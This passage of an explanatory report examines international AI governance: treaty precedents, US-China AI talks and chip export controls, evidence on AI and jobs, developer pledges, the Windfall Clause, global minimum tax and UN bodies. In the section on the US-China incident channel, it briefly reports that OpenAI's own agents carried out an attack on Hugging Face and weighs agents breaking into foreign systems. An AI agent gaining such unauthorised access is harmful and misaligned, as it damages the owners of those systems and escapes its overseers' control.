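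The biological weapons treaty shows how long a breach can last without inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site, and Russia's president admitted the cause only in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and defence research. AI developers would probably raise the same objections to inspections of their work.

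The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did best, and it had no inspectors. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was in nearly every country's interest, and all of them eventually joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions soon fell. The episode should worry sceptics about as much as it reassures them, because Chinese companies broke the ban but were caught and stopped.

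The Montreal Protocol's success will be hard to repeat with AI. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so giving up CFCs cost them fairly little, but the only substitute for a more capable model is another one as capable. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because a training run releases nothing into the air that neighbouring countries could measure.

AI chips are more like enriched uranium, since they are scarce, expensive and made in only a few factories, but a small team can do some AI research with ordinary equipment, as in biology. An agreement made while training still takes thousands of chips would have a good chance of working like the nuclear agreement, though it will come to resemble the biological agreement if training keeps becoming more efficient at the present rate.

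### What the United States and China have agreed

No existing agreement between states limits how capable an AI model may become. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

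Trump did not want the talks to lead to new limits. Before the summit he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said China held the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi Jinping said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

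The channel could be useful if AI agents from one country break into computers in the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to another country's systems would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects that an alert would require something more serious, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on November 17th it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

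Triolo adds that both governments first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. A warning also can't come before the developer knows what has happened. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack only a week after the attack peaked. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's systems, the Chinese government would have spent that week wondering whether the American government had done it.

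Bessent said on November 10th that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a small but useful start, because two countries can't agree on a safety standard until they know how to measure it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19th. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. This goes further than an understanding of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding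 will work or be checked. China's state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

Trump's tone had changed since September. Frudd reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The two were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. McGuire thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results.

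The United States is tightening its export controls. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is the H200, a step below the best. On November 16th, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department added restrictions that also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

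These controls could help an agreement as well as hinder one. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Keeping China short of chips therefore gives the United States more time to respond to a breach. The United States could also offer to loosen the controls as part of an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could replace blanket bans with conditional sales if inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips.

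But the controls also push China to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build a domestic supply, and he thinks they are probably many years behind. Inspectors could start counting chips from Nvidia's sales records, but they would have no such records for chips that China designed and made itself. So the longer the controls last, the harder it may become to check an agreement.

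## Agreement between states on jobs, taxes and access to AI

An agreement that prevented every AI accident could still leave many people worse off. Suppose the company in the four-week example waits, the test finds nothing alarming and the model goes on sale. An American insurer uses it to answer customers' calls and ends its contract with a call centre in Manila. The insurer saves money, the developer earns a fee and 500 people at the call centre lose their jobs. Nobody has broken a safety rule, so a treaty that limits training runs would not help those workers.

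People disagree about what, if anything, AI developers owe workers whose jobs AI replaces. Most proposals involve help for these workers, taxes paid where a developer's customers are, or access to AI for countries too poor to build their own. A company can offer some of this by itself, but how much governments would have to do depends on how many jobs AI could replace.

### What has happened to jobs

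The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. The paper uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and tracks employment by age from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. A revision later that year raised the estimate to 16 percent. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar decline.

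The relative fall of 16 percent compares young people's employment in the most exposed occupations with their employment in the least exposed, so it isn't the share of jobs that disappeared. If their employment in the least exposed occupations grew by 10 percent, for example, their employment in the most exposed would be about 8 percent below where it started (1.10 × 0.84 = 0.92).

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, teaching and programming, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average,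 but the estimates ruled out an average change in earnings or hours of more than 1 percent.

Both results could be right. The Danish study averages over workers of all ages, while the American one finds the decline among people starting out. A survey of people in work can also miss jobs that employers never fill. However, the American study does not directly measure who used AI, and technology companies had other reasons to stop hiring juniors after 2022, including higher interest rates and a hiring spree during the pandemic. The Stanford team tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm and leaving out technology companies, and the gap remained. AI is therefore a likely cause of at least part of the decline, though this is not proven.

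The data in both studies end in 2025 or earlier, before models that can finish a task that takes a person a working week, so they are a poor guide to how many people will need help in 2028. Amodei wants governments to begin by measuring displacement better, since they hold data that companies do not. He also proposes wage insurance. Under a scheme that covers half the gap in pay, someone who loses a $60,000 job and takes a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year. Employers who avoid layoffs could get tax breaks. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei expects much of the workforce to need long-term income support, which governments could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

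### What companies have promised to give

In October 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, committed 5 percent of its stock to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The fund could make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* adds that the fund could receive another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above set baselines, if the board agrees. The fund can't use its shares to pay for lobbying or political donations.

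At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before its listing, 5 percent of Anthropic is worth $75 billion. For comparison, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales that month. Yet $75 billion is only about $9 per person worldwide. Spent on wage insurance at $10,000 per person a year, it would support a million people for seven and a half years, or ten million for nine months.

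The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic in effect holds the shares until the fund gives something away. When Anthropic announced the plan, it still needed stockholders' approval and had not finished the rules for running the fund.

The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth may be worth more. Fortune (2026) estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion in January, but at November's offering price the pledge covers roughly $112 billion. The founders decide when to give it and to whom. About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a scheme that matches their donations of stock. Including the fund, Anthropic counts roughly 20 percent of its shares as dedicated to the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

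OpenAI's non-profit foundation already owns its stake of about $130 billion, which makes it a firmer source of money than a pledge. In October 2025 the foundation said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

All these gifts are in the developers' own stock, so they are worth most if the developers grow quickly. If AI displaced millions of workers while competition kept the developers' profits low, the funds would be small when many people needed them.

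### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a way around the companies' discretion. A developer would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the output of the world economy. The share owed would rise in brackets, like an income tax.

The table applies the paper's illustrative brackets to a company that earns $2 trillion in a year when world output is $100 trillion (a little less than today).

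| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | The first $100 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | The next $900 billion | 1 percent | $9 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | The next $9 trillion | 20 percent | $200 billion, on the $1 trillion that falls here |
| Above 10 percent | Everything else | 50 percent | 0 |

The company would owe $209 billion, about a tenth of its profit. A company that earned $150 billion would owe $500 million, and one that made a loss would owe nothing.

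The argument for signing early is that it costs a developer almost nothing while nobody knows which company will win. A developer that thinks it has a one-in-1,000 chance of earning $2 trillion gives up an expected $209 million, and may gain some goodwill from governments and staff. Once one company is clearly winning, it would have far less reason to sign.

The clause has two serious weaknesses. A company could shift its profits to an affiliate that had never signed it, and a company that earned 2 percent of world output would be hard to defeat in court.

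OpenAI's history also suggests that companies may drop such promises before they matter. From 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. It removed the limit in its October 2025 restructuring, and the non-profit received ordinary shares instead.

A board has the legal power to sign a Windfall Clause or set up a fund. Delaware lets corporations make reasonable charitable donations, and directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom to do so. But a board can't make its competitors contribute. If two developers each earn $10 billion and one gives away a fifth, its rival has $2 billion more to spend on chips. The donor can afford this for a while, especially if giving helps it hire, but a legislature could tax both companies so that neither is at a disadvantage to the other.

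A board also has no special claim to decide what the money is for. The directors might spend it on curing malaria when the workers in Manila would rather have two years' wages. According to Head Topics, Sarah Kreps of Cornell warns that people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. The people who receive a company's gifts cannot remove its directors the way voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike.

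### Taxing profits that can move

A government can tax every developer in its territory, but a developer can choose which country it reports much of its profit in. Suppose a French customer pays $100 to a developer's French subsidiary, which has local costs of $8. At a tax rate of 25 percent, France would collect $23 on the remaining $92. But if the subsidiary pays a $90 royalty to a sister company that owns the rights to the model in a country with no corporate tax, the subsidiary has only $2 of profit and France collects 50 cents.

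Tax authorities can challenge a royalty that is too high, but the right price is hard to determine for a model that nobody else sells. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinational companies moved 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

Data centres are harder to move once built, but before then governments compete to attract them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, complains that governments offer tax cuts and data centres to companies that warn of existential risks from their own products, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

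The best precedent for an agreement against this kind of competition is the 15 percent minimum tax. More than 130 countries agreed to it in 2021 in talks led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The tax applies to corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15 percent in some country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the group's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates can. In the French example, a government could collect $13.50 on the $90 in the haven. A country therefore gains little by refusing to join, since other governments can collect the tax it doesn't.

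The tax exempts international shipping, pension funds and very small operations, among others. The exemption that matters most for AI lets a group exclude profit equal to a percentage of its local payroll and physical assets. The percentage falls each year until it reaches 5 percent in 2033. At that rate, a developer with $50 billion of data centres in a country could earn $2.5 billion a year there without owing any minimum tax. The agreement therefore limits competition for profits booked where a company has few staff or assets, but still lets countries compete for data centres.

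The United States has since obtained a much larger exemption. In 2025 Congress was considering a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped it after the other G7 members agreed to exempt those companies. The wider group of countries accepted the arrangement in January 2026. Corporate groups with American parents, including all five leading developers, no longer owe a foreign government top-up taxes on profits earned outside its country, but they still owe any minimum tax it charges on profits earned there. The precedent shows that more than 130 governments can agree on a tax, but also that the developers' home country can obtain an exemption for them from much of it.

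Even a perfect minimum tax would do little for countries where a developer has customers but no operations. A companion plan would have let these countries tax part of the profits of companies with revenue above €20 billion. A quarter of any profit above 10 percent of revenue would have been taxable where the customers were. A developer with €50 billion of revenue and €15 billion of profit would have had €10 billion above that threshold, and countries would have shared the right to tax €2.5 billion of it. The plan needed American ratification and has stalled. Some countries tax digital sales directly instead, and the United States has threatened them with tariffs. Canada withdrew its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

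Governments are negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, where poorer countries have more influence than at the OECD. One of its first two protocols would cover services sold across borders, including AI. A round of talks opened in Nairobi on November 30th 2026, in what the campaign group War on Want calls the final year of negotiations. War on Want's *The UK Government Must Support a Global Tax Treaty* criticises Britain for opposing the treaty. The United States walked out of the talks in 2025, so the convention could bind many of the countries where the developers have customers but not the country where they are based.

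### The case for leaving it to national policy

Many economists would say that none of this needs a new agreement. Countries already run unemployment insurance, retraining and pensions, and pay for them through taxes that don't depend on where a company reports its profits. Value added tax is due where the customer lives, so moving a royalty to a tax haven doesn't reduce it. Employees pay income tax where they work. The United States could tax all five leading developers if Congress wanted to. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a profit of $2 trillion would raise $420 billion in tax, about twice what the Windfall Clause would raise. Amodei expects that fast growth would create the tax base for shared prosperity.

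National policy also lets countries try different approaches. Denmark, which makes it fairly easy to dismiss people but supports them generously while they look for work, might choose differently from the United States. Countries would have to settle such differences before an international scheme could pay anyone.

For rich countries this argument is mostly right, and for the United States it is nearly conclusive. It is weakest for the Philippines, whose call centres and other outsourced services employ about 1.8 million people. In the opening example, the developer's profit and its customer, an insurer, are both in the United States. The Philippines could charge value added tax on AI that Filipinos buy, but it can't tax a sale from one American company to another. It would lose the income tax of 500 people just when they needed support. Even a tax paid in the customer's country wouldn't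 help, because the harm is in a country that has neither the developer nor the customer.

An agreement between states could, in principle, send poorer countries some of the gains from AI. These transfers would look more like foreign aid than tax, and most rich countries have never met the UN's 1970 target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Poorer countries might receive more if they had something to offer in return.

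### Access in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers benefits to states that forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on other states to help if they can. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poorer countries use nuclear techniques to treat cancer and control crop pests. The states with nuclear weapons also promised, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament, and other states have complained for decades that the promise has not been kept.

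*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries and keep the most advanced chips from states that refuse to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers an international partnership that would develop or buy frontier systems and give poorer countries access to them. A poor country that joined might get computing time, models for its hospitals and training for its engineers. In return, it would promise not to host developers trying to escape the rules elsewhere.

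Nuclear history gives a reason for caution. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. This may be partly because countries interested in weapons sought more help, but the training and materials also made a bomb easier to build.

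AI allows a safer form of sharing. A developer can let a foreign hospital use a model over the internet without handing over the weights, and can cut off a user who tries to build a weapon. But the power to cut off users also makes this kind of access less attractive to other countries. A country whose hospitals relied on an American model would have to trust every future American president not to cut them off, and the US government has already forced Anthropic to suspend its best models once.

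Offering states access to a slightly better model may not persuade them to accept much restraint, because downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Chips and electricity are scarcer than models, and researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. An offer to build one and run it jointly would probably be worth more to a poor country than a subscription to Claude, and inspectors could see how it was used.

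### What the UN bodies and the Dumfries House Principles promise

No agreement of this kind is in force. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that could prepare for one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly asked them to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its subjects include AI's social and economic effects and how to help poorer countries develop the technology.

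Neither body can require anything. The panel can't demand a developer's data, and the dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs. Both exclude military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's membership, but the United States voted against it. Still, an agreed account of what is happening to jobs in 50 countries would be valuable, since two good studies of two rich countries reached different conclusions.

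The most recent promises came from companies. On December 4th 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, published ten Dumfries House Principles. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III gathered AI executives in September. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped write them.

Several of the principles concern who gains from AI and who pays. One, quoted in LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, is that "The benefits of Al and its burdens should be shared fairly". Others hold that AI can and should expand decent work and improve education for young and disadvantaged people. The text doesn't specify who would pay or how much, so a company could support all of it while paying no tax in the countries where its customers live.

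The principles are more specific about danger and power. They state that "technical power confers no right to govern" and that people must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. They also acknowledge that companies cannot set some limits themselves. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help, and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement.

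Accounts differ on how far the companies have committed themselves. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them signatories but considers it unclear whether the principles bind them. Freedom Bunker reports that none has formally signed, and that there is no enforcement or duty to report progress. The principles are probably not binding, since their aim, according to the launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The White House Accord also has gaps, but it does set deadlines.

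Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI for its leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. He says his concern is keeping people in control of AI, but the G20 also endorsed the minimum tax in 2021 and could take up jobs and access if its members wished. The United States and China are members but the Philippines is not, so its government would depend on others to raise the case of the call-centre workers.
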